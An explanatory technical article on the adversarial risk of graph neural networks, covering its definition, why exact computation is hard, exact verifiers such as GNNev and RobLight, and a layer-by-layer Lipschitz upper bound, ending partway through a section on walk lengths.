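# Upper bounds on the adversarial risk of graph neural networks

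## Attacks on graph neural networks and the meaning of adversarial risk

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, such as the accounts on a social network or the atoms of a molecule, and edges, each of which links two nodes. Researchers use GNNs to sort scientific papers by topic, screen candidate drugs and recommend products. Some of these uses attract people who profit from a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry data, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) pointed out that spammers add false information to social networks and fraudsters manipulate online reviews.

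Anyone who deploys a GNN in such a setting needs to know how much damage an attacker could do to the model and whether that damage is acceptable. Adversarial risk measures the damage as the expected harm to the model's predictions from changes to its input within a stated budget. On most real graphs nobody can compute this risk exactly, so researchers prove an upper bound, a number the risk cannot exceed, and judge the model by that bound.

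In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. On Cora, a standard test graph of scientific papers, the best attack on an undefended, already trained network changed the prediction for 32% of its target nodes by adding or removing one edge per target. When a defence called GNNGuard protected the trained network, no attack of this kind exceeded 8.4%. Each target had its own one-edge budget, so the 32% result does not mean that a single edge can change the predictions for 32% of Cora. It is also only the best result from seven known attacks, and another attack might do better.

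### Graphs and graph convolutional networks

The model takes a graph with $n$ nodes as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with a 1 wherever an edge links two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, containing the data attached to that node, called its features. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version of Cora in which the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each paper has 1,433 features that record the words in it.

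In node classification, the model predicts a label for every node of one large graph from the known labels of a few. For Cora, Kipf and Welling gave their model the topics of 20 papers in each of seven classes and had it predict the rest. In graph classification, the model predicts one label for a whole graph, such as a molecule. It must first combine the rows of all the nodes into a single vector, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) note in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that it can do this by simply adding them.

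Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the one that most of the bounds concern. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(\ell-1)}\,W^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $H^{(\ell-1)}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, a table with one row per node. For the first layer, it contains the node features. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by $W^{(\ell)}$, the matrix of weights learned in training, recombines the columns. The activation function $\phi$ then acts on each entry separately; the usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. After the last layer, the softmax function converts each node's row into a probability for each class.

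To build the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$, one adds a self-loop to every node (an edge from the node to itself) and then divides the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including the self-loop. For example, if a citation links a paper with three neighbours ($d = 4$) to one with eight ($d = 9$), its entry in $\hat{A}$ is $1/\sqrt{36} = 1/6$. Each layer carries information one link further, so in the common two-layer GCN a prediction depends on everything within two links of the node.

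Unlike a GCN, Xu and colleagues' graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums over a node's neighbours without normalising by degree.

### What the attacker changes, and when

A feature attack changes the data attached to nodes but not the edges. On Cora, that would mean altering the words of some papers. A structural attack adds or deletes edges, for example by creating fake friendships on a social network. An attacker can also combine the two.

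Neither kind of attack has to modify the target node itself. A GCN combines the features of neighbouring nodes, so a change to one node affects the predictions for others. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that the fraudster does not control.

Structural attacks are harder to analyse than feature attacks. A new edge fills in a blank entry of $\hat{A}$ and also raises the degree of both its endpoints. If the paper with $d = 4$ above gains a citation link, its $d$ becomes 5, and the entry for its old neighbour falls from 0.167 to $1/\sqrt{45}$, about 0.149. The matrix $\hat{A}$ also enters the computation at every layer, whereas the features enter only at the first. Normalising by degree gives well-connected nodes some protection, because one edge among a hundred has little weight. Ngo and colleagues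 found that attacks on the best-connected nodes succeeded only 5 to 28% of the time, even with no defence in place.

Attacks also differ in timing, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) divides them into evasion and poisoning on this basis. In an evasion attack, the attacker acts after training, when the model's weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data before the model is trained on it. The bounds on adversarial risk concern evasion, since they limit how far the output can move for given weights.

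Zügner and colleagues objected early on that fixed weights are the wrong assumption for node classification. The model trains on the graph containing the nodes it must classify, so changing the graph normally means retraining. The objection is a good one for a fixed dataset such as Cora, but it is weaker when a company trains a model once and then applies it to accounts that keep changing. For an undefended GCN on Cora with one edge per target, Ngo and colleagues measured nearly the same damage from evasion (at most 32.1%) and poisoning (at most 33.5%). Even so, a proof about fixed weights does not carry over to a retrained model.

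### Building the definition

This line of work takes its definition of adversarial risk from *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024). The paper is mainly about a defence that adds random noise inside the network, and it defines adversarial risk to show that the noise helps. Each of the definition's several parts involves a choice.

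The definition of adversarial risk starts with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the graphs that the model will receive. For a molecule classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ describes which molecules the model receives and how often. For node classification on one fixed graph, $\mathcal{D}$ can assign probability 1 to that graph.

Next comes the set of changes that the attacker may make. This needs a distance between the original graph $(A, X)$ and a changed one $(\tilde{A}, \tilde{X})$, for which Ennadir and colleagues use

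$$d\big((A,X),(\tilde{A},\tilde{X})\big) = \min_{P}\Big(\lVert A - P\tilde{A}P^{\top}\rVert_2 + \lVert X - P\tilde{X}\rVert_2\Big).$$

The matrix $P$ renumbers the nodes. Node numbering is arbitrary, so the distance is a minimum over all renumberings, which makes it zero for two copies of a graph that differ only in numbering. The double bars with a subscript 2 denote the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker may move the graph, and $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(A,X)$ is the set of all graphs within that distance of $(A,X)$. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, weight the two terms separately, so that a change to the edges can count for more or less than a change to the features.

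A budget in the spectral norm limits where edges can be added as well as how many. Adding one edge to a graph changes $A$ by a matrix of spectral norm 1, and so does adding ten edges that share no nodes. If all ten edges meet at a single node, the norm is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. A budget of 1 therefore permits many scattered edges but not two new edges at the same node. Zügner and colleagues, and Ngo and colleagues after them, instead count individual changes, so ten edges count as ten wherever they are added. Budgets with the same numerical value can therefore allow very different attacks, depending on the measure. Abbahaddou (2026), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, lists further options, including the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

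The third part is an output distance $d_{\mathcal{Y}}$, which measures how far the model's output moves. Ennadir and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, because their noisy network has a random output. Other choices are the Euclidean distance between output vectors and the share of nodes whose predicted class changes. The risk has the same units as the chosen distance.

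The output distance compares the model's output on the changed graph with its own output on the original graph. It doesn't use the correct labels, which makes sense since an attacker seldom knows them. But this means a useless model can have a low adversarial risk, so the risk is meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy. For example, a model that gives every node the same label has a risk of zero. Something similar happened in the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, where GNNGuard deleted every edge of a graph called Chameleon and all the attacks then scored 0%.

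What remains is to combine the harm from all the allowed changes into one number. There are two ways of doing it:

$$\text{average risk:}\quad \mathcal{R}_\epsilon[f] = \mathbb{E}_{(A,X)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{A},\tilde{X})\in\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(A,X)}\Big[d_{\mathcal{Y}}\big(f(\tilde{A},\tilde{X}),\,f(A,X)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{worst-case risk:}\quad \mathcal{R}_\epsilon[f] = \mathbb{E}_{(A,X)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{(\tilde{A},\tilde{X})\in\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(A,X)} d_{\mathcal{Y}}\big(f(\tilde{A},\tilde{X}),\,f(A,X)\big)\Big]$$

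Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, $f$ is the model, and sup is the largest value over the set (or the value that the worst changes approach, if none attains it). Both formulas average over graphs, but for each graph the average risk uses the mean over all changes within the budget, while the worst-case risk uses the most harmful change. The mean also depends on how likely each change is, which the 2024 definition does not specify. The natural reading is that all changes count equally.

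The 2024 paper used the average. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, moved the supremum inside and described this worst-case version as the most common in the literature. It also matches a capable attacker, who does not pick changes at random. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, likewise look for the feature changes that shift a GCN's output the most, with a limit on how many binary features the attacker may flip.

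A toy case shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a model receives only two graphs, equally often. Each graph has ten nodes, and the budget permits exactly four changes to each graph. Let the output distance be the share of nodes whose predicted class changes.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
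| Second graph | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average risk is the mean of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.15. The worst-case risk is the mean of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.45.

### Upper and lower bounds

With eight changes in all, anyone can fill in the table, but a real graph permits far too many to check one by one. According to *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), even deciding whether a budget of edge changes can alter one node's prediction is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it.

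Ennadir and colleagues wrote in 2024 that quantifying the precise risk "poses a significant challenge", and proposed to work with an upper bound instead. They call a model $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robust if

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon[f] \leq \gamma,$$

that is, if its adversarial risk under the budget $\epsilon$ is at most $\gamma$. The 2025 paper keeps the same wording for the worst-case risk, so a claim of $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robustness is incomplete until one knows which risk it refers to. The toy model is $(\epsilon, 0.3)$-robust on average but not in the worst case.

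Every model with a finite risk is $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robust for a large enough $\gamma$, so the label alone does not certify a model as safe. The user has to decide whether $\gamma$ is low enough for the task, and Ennadir and colleagues suggest that a higher $\gamma$ could be acceptable for a social network than for a financial application.

Now suppose that nobody can see the table. A researcher runs an attack that happens to find the third change on the first graph and the fourth on the second. The damage is 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. The worst-case risk must be at least 0.2, because the most harmful changes do at least as much damage as the ones the attack found. Every attack experiment gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk in this way, including the 32% on Cora (for those targets and that budget). The result is not a lower bound on the average risk, which in this example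 is 0.15, less than the 0.2 from the attack.

A second researcher uses the model's weights to prove, without running any attack, that the worst-case risk is at most 0.7. The true risk therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Whether the model is acceptable depends on the tolerance $\tau$, the highest adversarial risk that the application can accept. With $\tau = 0.8$ the model passes, because no attack within the budget can push the risk above 0.7. With $\tau = 0.1$ it fails, because the attack already achieved a risk of 0.2. With $\tau = 0.5$ the two bounds can't settle the question. The true risk of 0.45 is acceptable, but the upper bound is too loose to prove it.

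An upper bound is tight if it is close to the true risk and loose if it is far above it. A proven bound of 0.46 would have been tight and would have settled the case of $\tau = 0.5$. A bound of 1 would be vacuous, because at most all of the nodes can change class. Ennadir and colleagues sometimes write "tighter" where they mean lower, but tightness depends on the true risk as well as the bound. A bound of 0.7 is tight for a model whose true risk is 0.69 and loose for one whose true risk is 0.05, and the bound alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

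## Why the exact risk is out of reach on real graphs

Computing the worst-case risk exactly requires knowing the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, finding the most harmful change to each graph, and averaging the harm. Finding the most harmful change is the hardest part.

### The obstacles to a direct computation

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown in most applications. The developer of a molecule classifier, for example, has only a collection of molecules. But estimating the risk from a sample is an ordinary statistical problem. Suppose the harm always lies between 0 and 1, and the developer can find the exact worst-case harm for each of $m$ molecules drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the mean of those harms is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2m)}$ of the true risk with 95% confidence. That is about 0.10 for 188 molecules, the size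 of a standard test set called MUTAG. The unknown distribution is not a problem for node classification on one fixed graph.

The distance between graphs is defined as a minimum over all renumberings of the nodes, but one can usually avoid searching through them. For Cora's 2,708 nodes, that search would cover 2,708! orderings, a number with more than 8,100 digits. A GNN for graph classification gives the same output however the nodes are numbered. If a changed graph is within the budget under some renumbering, the renumbered copy is within the budget without further renumbering and does the same harm, so it is enough to search with the numbering fixed. The argument also works for node classification, provided that the output distance compares each node with itself after the renumbering.

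No such trick removes the sheer number of changes. Cora has $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ pairs of nodes, and an attacker can flip any of them, which means adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. With a budget of five flips, the number of changed graphs is

$$\binom{3{,}665{,}278}{5} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{30}.$$

At a thousand graphs per second, checking each flip on its own would take about an hour, every pair of flips about 213 years, and every set of five about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ years. If the attacker can only delete edges, there are still $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose five of Cora's 5,429 citation links, and checking them all would take 1.2 million years.

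A budget in the spectral norm can permit even more perturbations. A budget of 1 allows any number of flips that share no nodes, so the attacker could flip 1,354 of Cora's node pairs at once, and there are more than $10^{4000}$ ways to choose them.

Feature attacks are hard to search for a different reason. The harm to a GNN's prediction generally has many peaks as the features vary, so maximising it is a non-convex problem. If there were only one peak, one could reach the top by climbing from anywhere, even when features can take any value in a range and there are infinitely many possible changes. With many peaks, an attack that follows the gradient climbs one that may not be the highest. Once the edges are fixed and one knows which ReLUs output zero, the scores are linear in the features and the worst change is easy to find. But ten nodes with 32 ReLUs each have 320 ReLUs in total, which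 gives up to $2^{320}$ combinations to check.

### Why finding an attack can be as hard as subset sum

The evidence for hardness comes from a reduction, which turns every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. A large search space is not enough, because sorting a list also has an enormous number of possible answers and computers do it quickly. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt start from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given positive integers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ add up to exactly a given target $t$.

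They build a graph around a single node $v$, whose prediction the attacker wants to change. Each integer $s_i$ has a node $u_i$ with that integer as its only feature, and one more node $u_0$ has the feature $-t$. Each of these nodes has an edge into $v$, which has the feature 0. The attacker may delete up to $n$ of the $n+1$ edges. Keeping the edge from $u_i$ corresponds to putting $s_i$ in the subset.

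The network has two layers. The first adds up the features of the nodes that still have an edge into $v$. If the total is $S$, the layer stores $\text{ReLU}(S)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-S)$, one of which is $|S|$ and the other zero. The second layer adds these two numbers and outputs two class scores:

$$\text{score of class 1} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{score of class 2} = |S|.$$

Since $S$ is a whole number, class 1 wins only if $S = 0$. The attacker cannot delete every edge to get there, because that would take $n+1$ deletions. So the edge from $u_0$ must stay, and the remaining integers must add up to $t$. An attack therefore exists exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

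For example, take the integers 3, 7, 12 and 20 and the target 23. With all the edges in place, $S = 42 - 23 = 19$ and the prediction is class 2. If the attacker deletes the edges from 7 and 12, then $S = 3 + 20 - 23 = 0$ and the prediction changes to class 1. An algorithm that could always find such attacks quickly would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

A proposed attack is easy to check by running the network, so deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the prediction is safe is coNP-complete. The result carries over to adversarial risk. Let $\mathcal{D}$ contain only this graph, and let the harm be 1 if the class of $v$ changes and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is then 1 if the subset-sum problem has a solution and 0 if it does not. The average risk is also above zero only if there is a solution, so computing it exactly is just as hard, although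 sampling can estimate it.

The proof covers networks that combine neighbours by a sum or a mean, and for these a single fixed network is enough to show hardness. For networks that take the maximum over neighbours, the construction needs a network that grows with the number of integers, so it doesn't settle whether any fixed network of this kind is hard to verify.

The hard cases here are also rather artificial. Subset sum is only difficult when the integers have many digits; for small integers, a standard method solves it quickly by filling in a table of reachable sums. Cora's features are zeros and ones, so this construction does not show that Cora is hard. It shows that no method can be fast on every graph and network unless P = NP. Some methods may still be fast on many of them, and special cases may be solvable in polynomial time.

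### Undecidable and decidable questions

In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every GNN graph classifier whether some valid input leads to a given kind of output. The same holds for deciding whether all valid inputs receive the intended class. Both results apply when the inputs may be graphs of any size, with enough edges per node and sufficiently expressive features.

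Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph with two chains of nodes, one for each string, and edges between the chains where each tile begins. They then construct a GNN whose output is 0 exactly when its input graph represents a valid solution. Since a solution may be arbitrarily long, checking only graphs up to a fixed size could miss it.

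For node classifiers, by contrast, verification is decidable if the number of neighbours is limited. In a network with $k$ layers, replacing the part of the graph within $k$ links of the target with a tree of depth $k$ doesn't change the prediction. With at most $d$ neighbours per node, there are finitely many tree shapes, and for each shape the GNN becomes an ordinary feed-forward network, for which verification is decidable. This is still impractical, because with three layers and up to ten neighbours per node, a tree can have $1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911$ nodes, and the algorithm has to go through all the possible shapes. The limit on neighbours is essential. Sälzer and Lange note that verification becomes impossible again if the input specification can require a node linked to all the others.

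The undecidable case does not arise for adversarial risk around a given graph. Changing edges does not add nodes, so the attacker has finitely many edge sets to choose from. A computer could in principle try them all, but on real graphs this would take too long.

### What hardness means since October 2026

NP-completeness implies that no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP, which is still an open question.

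Researchers often make the stronger claim that a problem takes exponential time, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses has at most three terms. In January 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* described a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, as "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

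Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Any claim that exact verification of GNNs must take exponential time is therefore unsupported if it depends on either hypothesis, but the reduction from subset sum depends on neither.

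The refutation has not made verification faster in practice. A running time of $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ still grows faster than any polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. Translating a graph problem into 3-SAT can also make it bigger. If a problem with $m$ edges becomes a formula with $m^2$ variables, the faster algorithm may take longer than the $2^m$ steps needed to try every subset of edges.

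### Verification by constraint solving

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved exactly for particular graphs. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a tool that expresses the question as a set of constraints and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial solver for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

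The user first lists the fragile edges, the existing or possible edges that the attacker may change. For each fragile edge from $u$ to $w$, a variable $p_{uw}$ is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. In a network that sums over neighbours, the main constraints on each layer are

$$\sum p_{uw} \leq \epsilon, \qquad a_{uw} = \begin{cases}(1 - p_{uw})\,h_u & \text{if the edge exists}\\ p_{uw}\,h_u & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}, \qquad h'_w = \text{ReLU}\Big(W_1 h_w + W_2 \sum_u a_{uw} + b\Big).$$

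Here $\epsilon$ is the number of edges the attacker may change, $h_u$ is node $u$'s vector from the previous layer, $a_{uw}$ is what $u$ contributes to $w$, and $h'_w$ is $w$'s new vector. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$ come from training. Further constraints can limit the changes at each node and the range of each feature. The last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. Any values that satisfy all the constraints describe an attack, and if the solver proves that none exist, the prediction is safe.

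The system has up to $5N^2D$ continuous variables, where $N$ is the number of nodes in reach of the target and $D$ is the sum of the layer widths. For 200 nodes, 25 features, two hidden layers of width 32 and two classes, the limit is 18.2 million.

Bound tightening helps the solver rule out cases early by giving each variable the narrowest range that can be proved. Suppose a node has five neighbours with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker can delete edges. Without a budget, the sum could be anything from 0 to 15. With a budget of two deletions, at least three neighbours must remain, so the sum is at least $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. Hojny and colleagues worked out these ranges for sums in an earlier verifier, SCIP-MPNN, published in 2024. Liu and colleagues added formulas for the maximum and the mean. In a summing network on Yelp, a graph of online reviews, tightening reduced the average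 width of third-layer ranges from 7,880 to 712.

Even tightened ranges widen with depth. In the summing network on Cora, the average width was 0.58 in the first layer, 7.46 in the second and 91.94 in the third.

GNNev also builds its system of constraints one layer at a time, starting with the last layer and using the proven ranges in place of everything before it. If no attack is possible even within those ranges, the prediction is safe and the tool stops. Otherwise it adds the constraints for the layer before and tries again. This saves the most computation when the prediction is safe, because the earlier layers involve many more nodes.

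Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks, allowing only edge deletions and at most 300 seconds per task. To match SCIP-MPNN, they tested each prediction against only one rival class. On Cora with a budget of one deletion, both tools decided all 2,708 nodes, in an average of 5.1 seconds for GNNev and 13.8 for SCIP-MPNN. With a budget of 50, GNNev decided every node and SCIP-MPNN decided all but two.

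Whole-graph predictions were much harder to verify, even on small graphs. ENZYMES is a set of 600 protein graphs with about 33 nodes each. GNNev decided all of them with a budget of one deletion. With five deletions, it decided only 152, and SCIP-MPNN decided 35. A whole-graph prediction depends on every node and edge in the graph, while a prediction for one node of Cora depends on a small neighbourhood. However, a larger budget does not always make verification harder. With 50 deletions, GNNev decided 544 of the 600 graphs, and nearly all of those were open to attack.

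### Results on fraud data

Liu and colleagues also applied GNNev to two fraud detection graphs, Amazon (11,944 nodes and 351,216 edges) and Yelp (45,954 nodes and 98,630 edges). For feature attacks they used networks that average over neighbours, with test accuracies of 97.6% on Amazon and 80.5% on Yelp.

One of the Amazon features is username length, which a fraudster can easily choose. When GNNev varied only this feature, between 1 and 10, the prediction could change for 29.1% of the nodes tested. Across both graphs, letting a single feature range over all the values found in the data could change up to 75.8% of predictions, depending on the feature. GNNev finished all these runs within the time limit. Unlike an attack's success rate, these percentages cannot rise when someone invents a better attack, because GNNev also proved that the remaining predictions were safe from the same changes.

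But these results cover only 1,000 nodes from each graph, which Liu and colleagues sampled from those that the network classified correctly and that had between 2 and 200 nodes within three links. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so a typical account probably has far more than 200 others within three links. The tested nodes are likely to be the more isolated ones, and the 29.1% may not hold for the rest.

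### Verification by branching search

Lu, Tan and Benedikt's tool, RobLight, does not use a general-purpose solver. It marks every fragile edge as undecided and runs two quick checks. One runs the network with all the undecided edges left as they were. If the prediction has changed, the tool has found an attack. The other computes a range for each class score, as bound tightening does. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every rival's highest possible score, no attack exists in this part of the search.

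If neither check is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and splits the problem in two, with the edge present in one half and absent in the other. The half that differs from the original graph uses one unit of the budget. RobLight then repeats the checks on each half. It picks edges close to the target first, since they tend to affect the prediction most. It also stores intermediate results so that each step recomputes only the nodes affected by the last decision.

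With $m$ fragile edges, the search could need $2^{m+1} - 1$ rounds of checks. In practice it needs about $2^{\alpha(m+1)}$, where $\alpha$ was 0.29 for a summing network on Cora with a budget of ten deletions. At that $\alpha$, 30 fragile edges require around 500 rounds, compared with a maximum of 2.1 billion. The growth is still exponential, so if the same $\alpha$ held for 100 fragile edges, the search would need about 660 million rounds, or 55 minutes at the measured 0.005 milliseconds per round.

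Lu, Tan and Benedikt tested all three tools on four-layer networks with hidden layers of width 32. The networks sum over neighbours, the attacker can only delete edges, and each test considers one rival class. The table shows the share of Cora's 2,708 nodes that each tool decided within 300 seconds, with the average time for those nodes in brackets.

| Deletions allowed | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
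|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (0.01 s) | 82% (21 s) | 99.7% (27 s) |
| 2 | 100% (0.01 s) | 72% (44 s) | 95% (75 s) |
| 5 | 100% (0.04 s) | 61% (23 s) | 72% (65 s) |
| 10 | 99% (1.4 s) | 62% (19 s) | 63% (50 s) |

GNNev decided fewer nodes than SCIP-MPNN here, the reverse of the result for three layers. The extra layer may be the reason, but the set-ups also differed. Liu and colleagues ran SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi, while Lu, Tan and Benedikt used the open-source solver SCIP because the Gurobi version has a bug that can make it miss an attack. A verifier is exact only if its code is correct, and Liu and colleagues see an advantage here in solvers like Gurobi's, which can in principle produce a proof for a separate program to check. RobLight doesn't produce such a proof.

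RobLight is fast enough to find the largest number of deletions that each prediction can withstand. In a test against all rival classes on Cora, 580 of the 2,708 predictions (21%) could change after one deletion, while 1,447 withstood any number of deletions. Only 17 nodes reached the 600-second time limit. These numbers are exact, unlike the 32% that Ngo and colleagues obtained by attacking Cora. The two results are not comparable, however, because Ngo and colleagues used a different network and also allowed new edges.

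### Where exact answers are practical

Exact verification works best for small molecules and for predictions about single nodes in sparse graphs. On MUTAG, whose graphs have about 18 nodes, RobLight decided every task with up to five additions or deletions, in an average of 0.14 seconds. In the same test on ENZYMES, RobLight decided 94% of tasks and SCIP-MPNN decided 19%. These networks had four layers of width 16, plus a final step that combines the nodes. Lu, Tan and Benedikt know of no tool that has given exact results for a GNN with more than four layers or with hidden layers wider than 32.

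New edges in a large graph are a much bigger obstacle. A graph of 33 nodes has only 528 pairs, but on Cora any of the other 2,707 nodes could gain an edge to the target, and its neighbours could then affect the target's prediction too. RobLight's tests on Cora allowed only deletions. GNNev's tests included additions, but only one randomly chosen new edge per node. Both covered far fewer possible changes than are available to an attacker who can flip any five of Cora's 3,665,278 pairs.

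The tools also leave out much of what the definition of adversarial risk allows. They support sums, maxima and means over neighbours but not a GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, whose entries depend on the degrees of two nodes at once. They limit the number of changed edges but not the spectral norm of the change. They give the attacker a new budget for each prediction, so they do not measure how many predictions an attacker could change with one shared budget.

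## Deriving an upper bound layer by layer

One can calculate how much each layer of the network could enlarge a change, instead of searching through the possible changes. Multiplying these factors gives an upper bound on the change in the output. This takes a fraction of a second on Cora, covers every change within the budget, and works for a GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, which the exact verifiers do not support. However, the bound may be far above the true change.

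### How a feature change passes through a GCN

Suppose an attacker replaces the features $X$ with $\tilde{X}$, moving each node's row by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. (A budget of $\epsilon$ in the spectral norm implies this, since no row of a matrix is longer than the matrix's spectral norm.) Let $\delta_v^{(\ell)}$ be the distance between node $v$'s rows after layer $\ell$ with and without the attack. Before the first layer, $\delta_v^{(0)} \leq \epsilon$.

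The activation function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs are never further apart than their inputs. ReLU, for example, leaves 3 and 5 two apart, brings −1 and 2 from three apart to two, and maps all negative numbers to zero. The hyperbolic tangent is also 1-Lipschitz.

The weight matrix can enlarge a difference, but only by a factor of its spectral norm. Then there is the graph. A node's new row is a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, so if each row $u$ has moved by $\delta_u$, the sum moves by at most $\sum_u \hat{A}_{vu}\delta_u$. It moves that far only when all the differences point in the same direction. Putting these facts together gives

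$$\delta_v^{(\ell)} \leq \lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert_2 \sum_u \hat{A}_{vu}\,\delta_u^{(\ell-1)}.$$

Each layer therefore contributes one weight norm and one multiplication by $\hat{A}$. After $L$ layers,

$$\delta_v^{(L)} \leq \epsilon\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert_2\;\sum_u \big(\hat{A}^L\big)_{vu}.$$

The last factor is the sum of row $v$ of $\hat{A}^L$. The entry for $v$ and $u$ is the sum over all $L$-step walks between them, each weighted by the product of the entries of $\hat{A}$ along it. A step may follow an edge or stay at the same node through a self-loop. The row sum, or walk sum, thus includes every route by which a change can reach $v$.

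Many implementations also add a constant bias vector at each layer. The bias cancels in the difference between the two outputs, so the bound does not change. The bound also holds after softmax, because softmax is 1-Lipschitz, as Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020) point out in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses a sharper constant of 1/2 for softmax, which halves the bound after softmax.

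### A three-node path

Take three nodes in a line. With self-loops, the end nodes have degree 2 and the middle node has degree 3, so

$$\hat{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.500&0.408&0\\0.408&0.333&0.408\\0&0.408&0.500\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{A}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.417&0.340&0.167\\0.340&0.444&0.340\\0.167&0.340&0.417\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.340 between the middle node and an end node comes from two walks. One stays at the middle node and then moves to the end node ($0.333 \times 0.408 = 0.136$), and the other moves to the end node and then stays there ($0.408 \times 0.500 = 0.204$). The two-step walk sums are 0.924, 1.125 and 0.924.

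Give each node a single feature and let the two layers have the weights 1.5 and 0.8, which are also their spectral norms. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the middle node's output can move by at most

$$0.1 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 \times 1.125 = 0.135,$$

and each end node's output by at most 0.111.

The bound is as tight as it can be in this case. If all the features are 1, every number in the network is positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The middle node's output is then 1.350. Raising every feature to 1.1 makes it 1.485, a change of 0.135, which equals the bound.

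### Walks of length L or L − 1

Abbahaddou and colleagues published a bound of this form in 2024, using other matrix norms, but their theorem counts walks of length $L-1$, as does Abbahaddou's thesis.

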